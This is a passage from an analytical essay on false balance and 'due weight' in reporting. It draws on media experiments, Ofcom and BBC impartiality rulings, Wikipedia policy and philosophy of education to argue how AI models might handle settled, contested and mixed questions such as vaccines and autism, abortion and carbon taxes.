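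In the last experiment all the guests spoke, but they divided the same arguments between them, so five supporters made no more points than one had before. A panel whose members each added new evidence might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge due weight (prominence in line with the evidence) by counting people or words. Giving the mainstream view five sentences and the dissenting view one may achieve little if the five never address the dissenting claim.

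Advance warnings helped modestly. Before showing people the article, Cook and colleagues described how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make scientists look divided. Those people put the consensus at 70.0 percent, about the same as people who saw no article. In Schmid and colleagues' second experiment, a warning that explained false balance in general terms reduced the damage to attitude, intention and confidence. In the third, it protected intention and confidence but had no significant effect on attitude. At best, the warning accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how much people changed.

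A warning could also do harm if shown before the wrong debate. The one in the German experiments left viewers to judge whether the coming debate was unbalanced. Showing it before a debate on whether to adopt a carbon tax might lead viewers to dismiss a reasonable opponent. None of these experiments tested that risk.

Rebuttal worked best in the televised debates. When a supporter of the vaccine answered the opponent's claims directly, viewers' attitudes, intentions and confidence all fell less than when supporters stayed silent, though they still fell. In the small first experiment, the effect on intention was not quite significant. In the two larger ones, rebuttal explained between 6 and 15 percent of the variation. Viewers who had also read the warning benefited from both.

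Schmid and colleagues point out that broadcasters cannot count on a rebuttal, because a guest may lack training or never get the chance to speak. An AI model writes the whole answer, so it can include the rebuttal itself. If it mentions the claim that vaccines cause autism, it can explain in the next sentence what researchers found when they tested that claim.

These experiments don't show how long the effects last. Koehler, Cook and colleagues, and Schmid and colleagues all questioned people in the same session, mostly within minutes. The effect of a warning or a single balanced article might wear off before the next news bulletin. People outside a laboratory also hear the same claims many times, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

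### Small effects, artificial texts and trust

The harm looks small, since a shift of a few points in perceived consensus, or 1.6 points on a film score, would not transform public opinion. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) argued against the original newspaper study that balanced reporting could not have confused Americans very much, because surveys repeatedly showed that most of them already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. But people can accept that claim and still badly underestimate how many scientists agree with it, as Cook and colleagues' participants did. Small effects also matter more when a newspaper, or a model with hundreds of millions of users, produces them every day.

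The experiments are also artificial. Koehler paid people 25 cents for a task of about five minutes. Cook and colleagues excluded 341 of their 1,092 recruits for failing attention checks, so those who remained may have read more carefully than ordinary newspaper readers. The invented disease kept existing opinions out of the German experiments, but existing opinions are a large part of the real problem. These studies give good evidence of the direction in which false balance shifts people's views, but much weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

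The most serious objection is that readers who know some scientists dissent may suspect a cover-up if an article never mentions them. Experts have also sometimes declared a consensus too early, and a journalist who left out the critics in those cases would have misled readers.

Pavić, Šuljok and Jurlina (2022), in *Balanced Reporting and Boomerang Effect*, found some support for this worry in 300 articles about COVID-19 vaccines on three Croatian news sites. Only 7 percent of the articles presented vaccination as mainly or completely controversial. Articles that implied more scientific disagreement attracted more negative comments, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with 1.69 times as many. But articles in which experts openly urged readers to get vaccinated also attracted more negative comments. This does not prove that the appeals caused the reaction, because people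 who post comments are not typical readers and editors may have published the appeals when public resistance was already high.

The climate experiment suggests a similar risk. The consensus statement raised average trust in climate scientists, but Cook and colleagues report that trust fell among strong supporters of free markets. Results from other experiments are mixed on whether such statements make these readers more sceptical.

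Neither study tested what happens when an article leaves out all dissent. They suggest that some readers resent pressure, which is a reason to explain the evidence without lecturing. Pavić and colleagues advise against presenting a consensus as absolute certainty or blaming people who hesitate. A writer can follow that advice and still mention dissenters, provided the writer also says how few they are and why most experts reject their claims. A parent who has read the revised Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on vaccines and autism will notice if a model's answer leaves it out. A better answer would state the page's claim and then describe the studies that contradict it.

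## Due weight in British broadcasting

British broadcasting law comes close to the researchers' advice to report the weight of evidence. Broadcasters must be impartial, but they can give each view due weight instead of equal time. Due weight suits settled questions much better than equal time does, but someone has to judge how much weight each view deserves.

### What "due" means

The *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom to set standards for television and radio, which it does in its Broadcasting Code. Section five of the code requires all news to be duly accurate and duly impartial. Other programmes must be duly impartial when they cover political or industrial controversy or current public policy, as Baxter (2023), an Ofcom director, explained. The rules can apply to a policy even if nobody disputes it.

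"Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. According to Ofcom (2019), the right approach can also vary with the type of channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster signals what it is doing. A phone-in with an opinionated host therefore has more freedom than a news bulletin. The host may argue for a position if the programme, or a series it belongs to, adequately represents other views. The licence holder may not use its programmes to promote its own opinions on these subjects. The FCC lifted a similar ban on American stations in 1949.

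The code is stricter about major matters, which are usually those of national or international importance. On these, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give each due weight, either in one programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. On lesser controversies, they can spread the views across a series, but they should normally tell the audience that the programmes are linked.

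A station that spends an hour on a proposed carbon tax must give a proper hearing to people who accept that the planet is warming but oppose the tax. It doesn't have to give any of the hour to someone who denies the warming.

### How the BBC moved away from two sides

The BBC reached a similar position through its own reviews. In 2007 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*. The seesaw stood for the old practice of balancing one party or interest against another. The Trust preferred the image of a wagon wheel, with unevenly spaced spokes pointing in many directions, because many disputes no longer followed party lines. The Trust also reported that, after a seminar with scientific experts, the BBC no longer thought the evidence justified equal space for opponents of the consensus on climate change. The Trust still wanted audiences to hear from dissenters.

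Including more views doesn't by itself prevent false balance. A programme with one climate scientist and four people who each blame the warming on something different is more misleading than a debate between two people. A later review dealt with this problem more directly.

Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust in 2011. He thought the coverage was generally good but found that some programme-makers applied impartiality too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. The review included a parody in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an opponent says five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about 4.5 but the debate goes on.

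The BBC appointed a science editor, as Jones had recommended. In a 2014 follow-up, the Trust reported that nearly 200 senior staff had attended workshops on science coverage, which taught that impartiality depends on the prominence of each view as well as the range of views.

The training did not prevent mistakes. In February 2014 *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme, interviewed the climate scientist Brian Hoskins alongside Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank critical of climate policy. The BBC later upheld a complaint that the programme had given Lawson's views on the science the same weight as Hoskins's, but *Today* invited Lawson back in 2017.

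### The Lawson interview

On 10 August 2017, *Today* ran five interviews about climate change because Al Gore, the former US vice president, had a new film opening in London. Gore said renewable energy was becoming cheap enough to make sense whatever people thought about emissions. The producers invited Lawson to answer that economic argument. Ofcom (2018) published a transcript of Lawson's interview with its decision.

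Lawson soon moved on to the science, saying that all the experts agreed extreme weather had not increased. The presenter, Justin Webb, responded with what Gore had said about hurricanes, which left listeners with one politician's word against another's. Lawson then said that the world's average temperature had slightly declined over the past ten years. Webb called this "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power.

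Both of Lawson's claims were false. One sentence would have been enough to correct the second, since 2016 was then the hottest year on record. Webb also introduced Lawson without saying that most climate scientists rejected his views.

The BBC partly upheld complaints from two listeners, who were not satisfied and took the case to Ofcom. In April 2018 Ofcom ruled that the programme had broken Rule 5.1, which requires due accuracy and due impartiality in news, because it was not duly accurate. Ofcom accepted that the BBC could choose its guests and had good reason to cover the economics of climate change. But Lawson's scepticism was well known, so the BBC should have expected him to raise the science and prepared Webb to challenge him.

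The 2014 complaint made the BBC's failure worse. The BBC told Ofcom that this time it had chosen not to put Lawson in a discussion with a scientist. That avoided the appearance of two equal experts, but it left nobody in the interview well placed to correct him.

Ofcom did, however, accept two of Lawson's economic claims as duly accurate. A complainant had disputed his statements that England had some of the highest energy costs in the world and that Britain taxed fossil fuels and did not subsidise them. The BBC showed that the first claim was arguable, because the ranking depended on whether the comparison used gas or electricity, homes or businesses, and prices with or without tax. On the second, the BBC's environment analyst had concluded the day after the broadcast that Gore was right about subsidies worldwide and Lawson was right about Britain.

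Ofcom handled this mixed question sensibly. It assessed Lawson's claims separately and faulted the programme only for the two that were wrong. It didn't require the BBC to exclude him, or to treat everything he said as suspect because some of it was false.

The BBC argued that a "forensic examination" of the premises behind every viewpoint would serve audiences badly and restrict free speech. That was a reasonable concern about live radio, where a presenter can't check every statistic in a five-minute interview. But the claims in this case were false, concerned the central facts of the subject, and came from a guest with a record of making similar ones.

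The BBC had also examined the disputed claims on *Today* the next day, but at 6:50 am, whereas the interview had gone out just after 8:30. Ofcom thought the timing was not ideal, because people tend to listen at the same time each day and many who heard the interview would have missed the later item. It still found that the BBC had not broken Rule 5.2, which covers correcting significant mistakes, partly because the BBC had also addressed the errors on its website.

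It was the first time Ofcom had found the BBC in breach since becoming its regulator in 2017. In September 2018 BBC News admitted in new guidance to staff that it got climate coverage wrong too often. It advised journalists that they did not need a denier for balance, just as they would not need someone to dispute a football score after the match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do, as long as interviewers knew their positions and could challenge them.

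### Who decides the weight

The BBC reached the right conclusion about climate change in 2007, but it refused to name the people who had attended its seminar and defended that refusal before a tribunal. The list, which a blogger found in 2012, included campaigners as well as scientists. This gave critics a fair reason to distrust how the BBC had weighed the evidence for global warming, although it did not weaken the evidence itself. A broadcaster that bases its coverage on expert opinion should say which experts it relied on and what evidence persuaded them.

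Those who judge due weight can also be too cautious. The BBC's complaints unit first described Lawson's two scientific claims as "at the least contestable". It changed this to "wrong" in January 2018, noting that Lawson's own think tank had since acknowledged the errors. In its first finding, the unit had repeated the mistake it was investigating, a failure to separate fact from opinion.

Political capture is a more serious danger. A government that controlled the regulator, or the health agency whose advice the regulator relied on, could have a false claim declared settled. The revised vaccine page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows that official sources can depart from the evidence. Due weight therefore works best when whoever judges the evidence must cite research that outsiders can check and can be overruled by someone independent.

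Broadcasters can challenge Ofcom's decisions in court, and Parliament can question its leaders. Ofcom can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence, as Booth explains in *The role and effectiveness of Ofcom* (2026). Its dealings with GB News, a television channel whose presenters include several right-wing politicians, show how difficult it is to use those powers consistently.

### GB News and politicians as presenters

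In 2023, shortly before the budget, two sitting Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, on a GB News programme they presented. Ofcom found that the programme broke the rules on major matters, according to Wiggin's *Ofcom holds GB News in breach of the due impartiality requirements*. The case was fairly simple because the presenters and their guest all belonged to the governing party.

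Other cases depended on whether a programme counted as news. Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless the circumstances are exceptional. Ofcom applied the rule to two editions of a show presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, and GB News challenged this in court.

In February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for GB News. She held that no programme can count as both news and current affairs, because the law treats the two differently, according to Newswav's *GB News wins High Court challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*. She quashed Ofcom's breach decisions on two programmes and sent them back to the regulator. Ofcom (2025) chose not to reinvestigate the programmes and withdrew three other breach decisions against GB News.

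Ofcom then proposed to extend Rule 5.3 so that politicians could not present news in any type of programme. Responses were "polarised", according to Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news*. Ofcom abandoned the change in October 2025 after broadcasters warned that it would amount to a ban on politicians presenting anything (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). Ofcom updated its guidance instead, and politicians can still present current affairs.

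The broadcasting scholar Steven Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, calls the distinction between news and current affairs an invention of the regulator with no basis in law. His claim is hard to reconcile with the judgment. But Barnett is right that the impartiality rules apply to current affairs too, so the distinction doesn't excuse a one-sided programme. The distinction also has little to do with what viewers see. Two former Ofcom executives, whom Barnett cites, studied a week of GB News evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day.

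The distinction also matters for facts, because the strongest protection against false claims depends partly on a programme's format. Ofcom could use Rule 5.1 against the Lawson interview because *Today* is a news programme. That accuracy rule does not cover a false claim about the climate on a current affairs show, where Ofcom has to consider whether the programme materially misled its audience or lacked impartiality.

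### The Sunak programme

In February 2024, with an election due within a year, GB News broadcast an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. More than 500 people complained, according to *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026). Ofcom decided that Sunak had been given a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000.

GB News said it had planned the programme as the first in a series with different party leaders, which the rules on linked programmes could have allowed. It argued that Labour had put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced its investigation. On 4 December 2026 Collins Rice rejected that defence because GB News should have made other arrangements. "There was no plan B," she said, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). She also refused GB News permission to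 challenge the fine itself, as Crane reported in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth* (2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

The decision seems right. A promise of balance later is worth little to viewers if the broadcaster can't deliver it, and a presenter could have put Labour's criticisms to Sunak on the night. But the court ruled nearly three years after the broadcast and more than two years after Sunak lost the election, so the penalty could only influence future programmes.

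### Complaints that Ofcom does too little

Ofcom has also struggled to explain why it investigates some programmes and not others. On 15 November 2025 GB News showed an interview with President Trump, and repeated it 12 hours later in a different programme. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics listed false claims about energy and climate change that the interviewer did not challenge. Ofcom decided not to investigate the first broadcast, but in April 2026 it opened an investigation into the second.

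A rule that takes account of the programme and its audience allows different decisions about the same interview. The delay is harder to defend, because Ofcom aims to assess complaints within 15 working days but took more than four months over this one. It had at first thought the complaint was about the earlier broadcast. In the House of Commons' *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee criticised how Ofcom had described these events to MPs.

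Public pressure has changed at least one set of Ofcom's decisions. The regulator first declined to investigate TalkTV programmes that included claims that carbon dioxide was "not a threat to the planet", but it announced two investigations after more than 15,000 people emailed, according to Down To Earth's *UK's broadcasting regulator Ofcom to investigate climate misinformation and bias*. These complaints had merit, but an equally large campaign could demand action against an accurate programme. In November 2026 the High Court also allowed a challenge to Ofcom's refusal to investigate TalkTV's coverage of transgender people, according to *WIN* (2026) by Good Law Project, the campaign group that brought the challenge.

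Ofcom's leaders say they must protect free expression as well as impartiality. In October 2026 its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that two critics of its approach should "set up a left-wing version of GB News". British law, however, puts the duty of impartiality on each broadcaster. Channels with opposite slants could produce a variety of views across television as a whole, as American stations may do now, but someone who watches only one channel would still hear mostly one side. The same would be true of someone who used only one AI model if each company's model had its own political slant.

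Ministers are considering several options for reform, Barnett reports. Chris Banatvala, who wrote Ofcom's broadcasting code, has condemned the regulator's approach to GB News (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*). GB News thinks Ofcom has been too hard on it. Criticism from both directions doesn't show that Ofcom has found the right level of enforcement. Ofcom could be too slow to deal with serious breaches and still leave broadcasters unsure what the rules require.

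### Wikipedia's version of due weight

Wikipedia applies due weight to text that volunteers write and edit, so it is a closer comparison for AI answers than a live interview is. Under its neutrality policy, an article should represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view held by a tiny minority may get no mention in a general article. For example, the article on the Earth does not need to discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, though a separate article can.

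Editors judge a view's prominence by reliable sources, not by what the public or other editors believe. Besides length, they must consider position on the page, amount of detail and choice of pictures, because each can give a view undue weight. This is a useful guide for AI models too, because paragraph order can slant an answer.

A model would have to apply the policy deliberately, because its training text may include thousands of websites that copied a false claim from one another. Such repetition is not evidence, so the claim that vaccines cause autism deserves little weight however often people post it.

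Wikipedia's method also depends on who decides which sources are reliable. Editors argue about this constantly, but they do so on public discussion pages, and anyone can see who changed an article and when. The method is less helpful on questions of values. If newspapers and academic journals published far more arguments on one side of the abortion debate, that would show which views their writers hold, not which moral view is right.

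### What AI developers could copy

A model could copy the way Ofcom handled Lawson's claims. If a user asks for the best case against subsidising renewable energy, the model should make the economic argument as well as a capable opponent of subsidies would, without a lecture on climate science. If the user also says the world has been cooling, the model should say plainly that this is false and give the temperature record, then return to subsidies.

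Developers could also prepare for predictable false claims, as Ofcom said the BBC should have done. They know that people will ask about vaccines and autism, stolen elections and global cooling. They can test whether the model corrects false claims about these topics, including when a user makes one while asking about something else.

The people around a broadcast are harder to reproduce. A BBC editor knew who was coming on the programme, and could brief the presenter beforehand and commission a correction for the next morning. Nobody at an AI company reads each answer before the user does. A developer can correct the model for future conversations, but users who have already read a mistake may never learn that it was wrong.

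A complaints body for AI answers would also have fewer complaints and less evidence to act on. Two complaints were enough to start the Lawson case because many people had heard the interview and Ofcom could listen to a recording. A model's false answer may have only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer and so is unlikely to notice the error.

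## Contested, settled and mixed questions, and how to answer each

A developer has to decide which questions are settled before it can give views their due weight. Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, because teachers have to decide when to endorse an answer and when to stay neutral. The choice is much the same for a model, except that a teacher has months to correct a bad lesson and a model may have only one reply.

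### Three tests for a contested question

The simplest test is whether people disagree, and Ofcom's definition of political controversy is close to it. Anyone can apply this test by reading a newspaper or an opinion poll, but it classifies far too many questions as contested. A few people deny that the Holocaust happened, and if disagreement were enough, their denial would turn a documented crime into an open question. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters wouldn't help much, since nobody has a principled way to choose the number and a well-funded campaign could reach it.

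Some AI researchers have come close to using this test. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,941 "debatable" questions, each with several viewpoints, to measure how much of the range of opinion a model covers. One example is how crop circles form, and its viewpoints include the claim that extraterrestrials made them. The researchers took their documents from domains such as .edu and .gov, but a university's web page can mention a theory about aliens without endorsing it.

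In 1981 the British philosopher Robert Dearden proposed a stricter test, under which a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand defended this "epistemic criterion" in 2008, then surveyed the objections and defended it again in *Revisited* (2025). The criterion depends on how good the dissenters' reasons are, not on how many people dissent. Hand applies the same standard to morality as to science, so a strong enough argument could settle a moral question too.

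A third test, which draws on the work of the education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, is whether the question divides citizens who share democratic values. Under this test, a policy question stays open while people seriously contest it in elections, courts and legislatures. Whether slavery is acceptable is not an open question, because nobody can defend slavery and also accept that citizens are equal.

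| Question | Do people disagree? | Can they reasonably disagree? | Does it divide citizens who share democratic values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Contested | Settled | Contested |
| Should abortion be legal? | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Are humans warming the planet? | Contested | Settled | Contested |
| Should a country adopt a carbon tax? | Contested | Contested | Contested |

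The tests give different answers to factual questions. The third test, if applied to facts, would leave the vaccine question open, because people who believe firmly in democracy can be wrong about vaccines. Tillson (2023) makes a related objection in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* to philosophers who would limit what schools teach to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson argues that their position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them.

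The tests agree that abortion is an open question, but its status is less secure under Hand's test, because a philosopher who found one side's argument decisive could declare the matter closed and expect models to answer accordingly. The democratic test keeps the question open as long as both sides appeal to values that a democracy recognises, such as a woman's liberty and the protection of human life.

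The best solution is to apply the reasonableness test to factual claims and the democratic test to values and policies. This gives up Hand's single standard, but it is safer for a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users. A developer that treated the abortion question as settled based on its own moral reasoning would impose that reasoning on all of them.

A settled question can still be heated. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. The vaccine dispute is mostly of the second kind. It is emotional, persistent and important to the public, so it feels contested even though the experts largely agree. Public disagreement is a good reason for a model to explain the evidence more fully, but it doesn't make the evidence more balanced.

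Classifying a question also doesn't fully determine how to answer it. In *The Controversy Over Controversies*, Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) argue for "soft-directive" teaching, which falls between endorsing an answer and staying neutral. A model can do something similar by stating a conclusion and giving its reasons in enough detail for the user to check and reject them.

### How surveys and reviews can mislead

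A model can't rerun vaccine studies, so it has to rely on signs that experts agree, such as surveys. In Koehler's study, 93 percent of a panel of economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. This is useful evidence on that comparison, but an economist who agreed could still oppose the tax because of its effect on poor households. A model that reported the result as "93 percent of economists support a carbon tax" would be claiming a consensus that the survey didn't find.

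A survey can also sample the wrong people. *Autism and Vaccines*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page revised in November 2025, reports that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a part. These parents know their children far better than any researcher does, but they can't see what would have happened without the vaccine. Researchers can estimate that by comparing large groups of children.

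Systematic reviews are usually better evidence, because reviewers search for all the relevant studies and judge their quality, but their technical language is easy to misunderstand. The CDC quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This means that the reviewers had too little good research on those vaccines to reach a conclusion, not that the chance of a link is 50 percent.

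McNutt and Dzau (2025), the presidents of two US national academies, objected to how the CDC had used this work. In *Statement on CDC's Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*, they pointed out that the 2012 review had found very few health problems caused by vaccines. Based on the academies' work as a whole, they support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC acknowledges that reviews of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine found no association with autism and rated the evidence as strong, but it disputes the underlying studies.

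Reviews can also include studies that later turn out to be wrong. In a 2014 federal review, reviewers found that a study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism met their criteria for reliability, but still considered the evidence for a link insufficient. The study's publisher retracted it in May 2026 because of "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. In early September, the CDC's page still described the study's findings without mentioning the retraction.

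The CDC's main argument is that studies have not "ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism. No study could meet that standard. Suppose researchers find that vaccinated and unvaccinated children have the same rate of autism, with a margin of error of 5 percent. They still haven't ruled out a 3 percent increase. Studying 100 times as many children would cut the margin to about 0.5 percent, which would not rule out a 0.3 percent increase. If "not ruled out" were enough to keep a question open, researchers could never settle whether anything was harmless.

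The CDC also cites a result about aluminium, which some vaccines contain, from the supplementary tables of a Danish study. In children born between 2007 and 2018, each extra milligram was associated with a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. But Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* reports that the full study of 1.2 million children found no link between aluminium in vaccines and autism. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some alarming results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. One striking result from such tables is therefore a reason for another study, but only weak evidence of harm.

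### When an official source leaves the consensus

Official statements are the easiest sign of consensus to find, but also the easiest for a government to change. In an earlier version of its page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the CDC told parents that nobody had found a link between autism and any vaccine ingredient. It changed the wording on 19 November 2025, and two days later Kennedy said he had personally ordered it to. Patient Care Online (2025) noted that the CDC was still telling parents elsewhere on its website that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism". A model that searched the site that week could have found official support for either answer.

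The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, with a footnote explaining that it remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. In July 2026 the CDC replaced this with a note that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy then agreed to support the administration's nominee to lead the agency, but still said the page was wrong, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026).

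Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, replied that researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic. The new footnote would be a poor argument even if they knew much less, because researchers can rule out one possible cause without knowing the actual causes, just as police can rule out a suspect who was abroad during a burglary without knowing who the burglar was.

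On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order did not directly mention autism, and the White House would not tell Seitz and Armour what research had informed the president's views. In early September the CDC's page still presented whether vaccines cause autism as an open question. The US government's official position had therefore moved away from the evidence, but the question was as settled as before.

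### COVID-19 and premature closure

Official bodies can also treat a question as settled too soon. In March 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China reported that the virus behind COVID-19 had most likely passed from bats to humans through another animal. The team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", as Al Jazeera's *COVID-19 origin still 'inconclusive' after years-long WHO study* recounts. Critics complained that the investigation lacked access and transparency and had not taken the leak theory seriously. A model that repeated the team's verdict as settled would have had an authoritative source but would still have overstated how much anyone knew, even if the virus did come from an animal.

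WHO then set up a new expert group, SAGO, whose 27 members worked on the question for more than three years. SAGO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that its origin would remain unresolved without more data. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences. Its director-general said both main theories remained possible.

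American intelligence agencies have not settled where COVID came from either. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence and without new intelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported. That month the agencies were still planning an independent panel to study the question, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

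In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, treated a laboratory origin as a fact in an announcement titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. It accused Anthony Fauci, the government's former infectious disease chief, of manipulating intelligence assessments. Even if true, that accusation would not show where the virus came from. A 2020 assessment declassified that month found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities needed for a laboratory accident, but did not conclude that one had happened, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*.

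The origin of COVID-19 remains a contested question of fact. Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July. An AI answer should include SAGO's finding that the evidence pointed towards animals, the fact that the CIA leans towards a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the fact that important data are missing. It doesn't have to give the two theories equal space.

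When an official body changes its position, it helps to check whether it had new evidence. The CIA had no new intelligence in 2025, and Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism by August 2026. It also helps to check whether bodies that don't answer to the same government agree, as they do on vaccines and autism but not on the origin of COVID-19. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) records that WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the autism question several times between 2002 and 2012 and found no support for a causal link. The committee's latest review reached the same conclusion, as did the presidents of the US academies.

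### How sure is sure enough

Even with these checks, a developer will sometimes be unsure whether a question is settled. The right answer then depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the question is settled, C the harm from premature closure and F the harm from false balance.

If the model treats the question as settled, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C. If it treats the question as contested, the expected cost is qF. Treating it as settled is better when

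(1 − q)C < qF, which rearranges to q > C/(C + F).

Suppose premature closure is three times as bad as false balance, with C set at 3 and F at 1. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. All these numbers are illustrative, including the expected losses below.

| Probability that the question is settled | Cost of answering as settled | Cost of answering as contested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
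| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.10 |

The probability that a question is settled, q, is different from the probability that a claim is true. Someone might think it 80 percent likely that COVID-19 came from an animal and still be almost certain that the question isn't settled, because 80 percent is well short of clear support. Then q might be only 0.05, and the model should treat the question as contested while saying which way the evidence leans.

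The harm done by each error also varies between subjects. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) defends Hand's criterion only for "momentous propositions", roughly those that matter a great deal. Whether vaccines cause autism clearly qualifies, since a parent who gets it wrong may leave a child unprotected against measles. If false balance did twice as much harm as premature closure, the threshold for treating a question as settled would fall to one third. But a model would then present some questions as settled when they probably weren't, which would be dishonest. A developer should therefore keep the threshold above one half, whatever the relative harms.

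C and F should measure harm to users and the public. A developer that counted only its own embarrassment would set C very high, and its model would hedge on almost everything.

Near the threshold, a model can also give its best judgment and say how uncertain it is. Suppose this answer carries a penalty of 0.3 whether or not the question turns out to be settled. With the same illustrative penalties for the other two answers, it is the best choice when q is between 0.3 and 0.9. Treating the question as contested is better below that range, and treating it as settled is better above it.

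### Splitting a mixed question

A mixed question has no single value of q, so the rule has to apply to each claim separately. Sometimes splitting a question removes most of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues list "Does birth order influence personality traits?" as debatable. One viewpoint they give is that birth order has no meaningful effect on broad personality traits, and another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests. Both can be true, so a model that presented them as opposing sides would create a false debate.

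The carbon tax is a mixed question. Warming is settled, and a tax would almost certainly reduce emissions, but the size of the reduction depends on how easily people can switch to cleaner energy. The effect on household budgets depends heavily on whether the government keeps the revenue or returns it.

Even perfect answers to these factual questions would leave a dispute about values. A good way to find the values in a mixed question is to imagine that everyone agreed on the facts and ask what they would still argue about.

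### What good answers look like

A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism should get a direct answer, followed by an explanation of why people still doubt it. For example:

> No. Researchers have compared the health records of millions of children and found no sign that the MMR vaccine raises the risk of autism. Many parents suspect a link because the first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get this vaccine. The CDC changed its website in 2025 to describe the question as open, but it did so without new research showing a link. The World Health Organization's experts have since reviewed the evidence again and found no link.

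The first sentence would be enough for a user in a hurry. The rest takes the parent's likely reasons for doubt seriously, including the CDC's position, and answers each one immediately, as the experiments on rebuttal suggest it should.

An answer about whether abortion should be legal needs the strongest case for each side, in words that its supporters would use themselves:

> People who think abortion should be legal argue that nobody should have to continue a pregnancy against her will, and that an embryo doesn't have the kind of moral claim that could justify forcing her to. People who think it should be illegal argue that a human life begins at conception, and that the law should protect that life as it protects everyone else's. Many people take a position in between, such as allowing abortion early in pregnancy or when the woman's health is in danger. People with any of these views can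 agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal.

An answer that summarizes each side's reasons on abortion should not say that opponents simply want to control women, or that supporters of legal abortion put convenience before life, because neither side would accept that description of itself. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this kind of answer by citing John Stuart Mill, who thought people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

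Stray and colleagues tested balanced answers with 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues, including abortion. Each answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On average, approval from the two sides differed by less than 5 percent. People liked these answers nearly as much as ones that took their own side; approval was less than 10 percent lower.

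This is encouraging, because a developer might expect users to leave for a model that agrees with them. But the participants rated single answers in a survey, and people choosing a model for daily use may behave differently. Two groups can also both approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues didn't test for this, because they chose questions driven by values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

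On the carbon tax, a model should begin with the agreed facts and then set out the choice:

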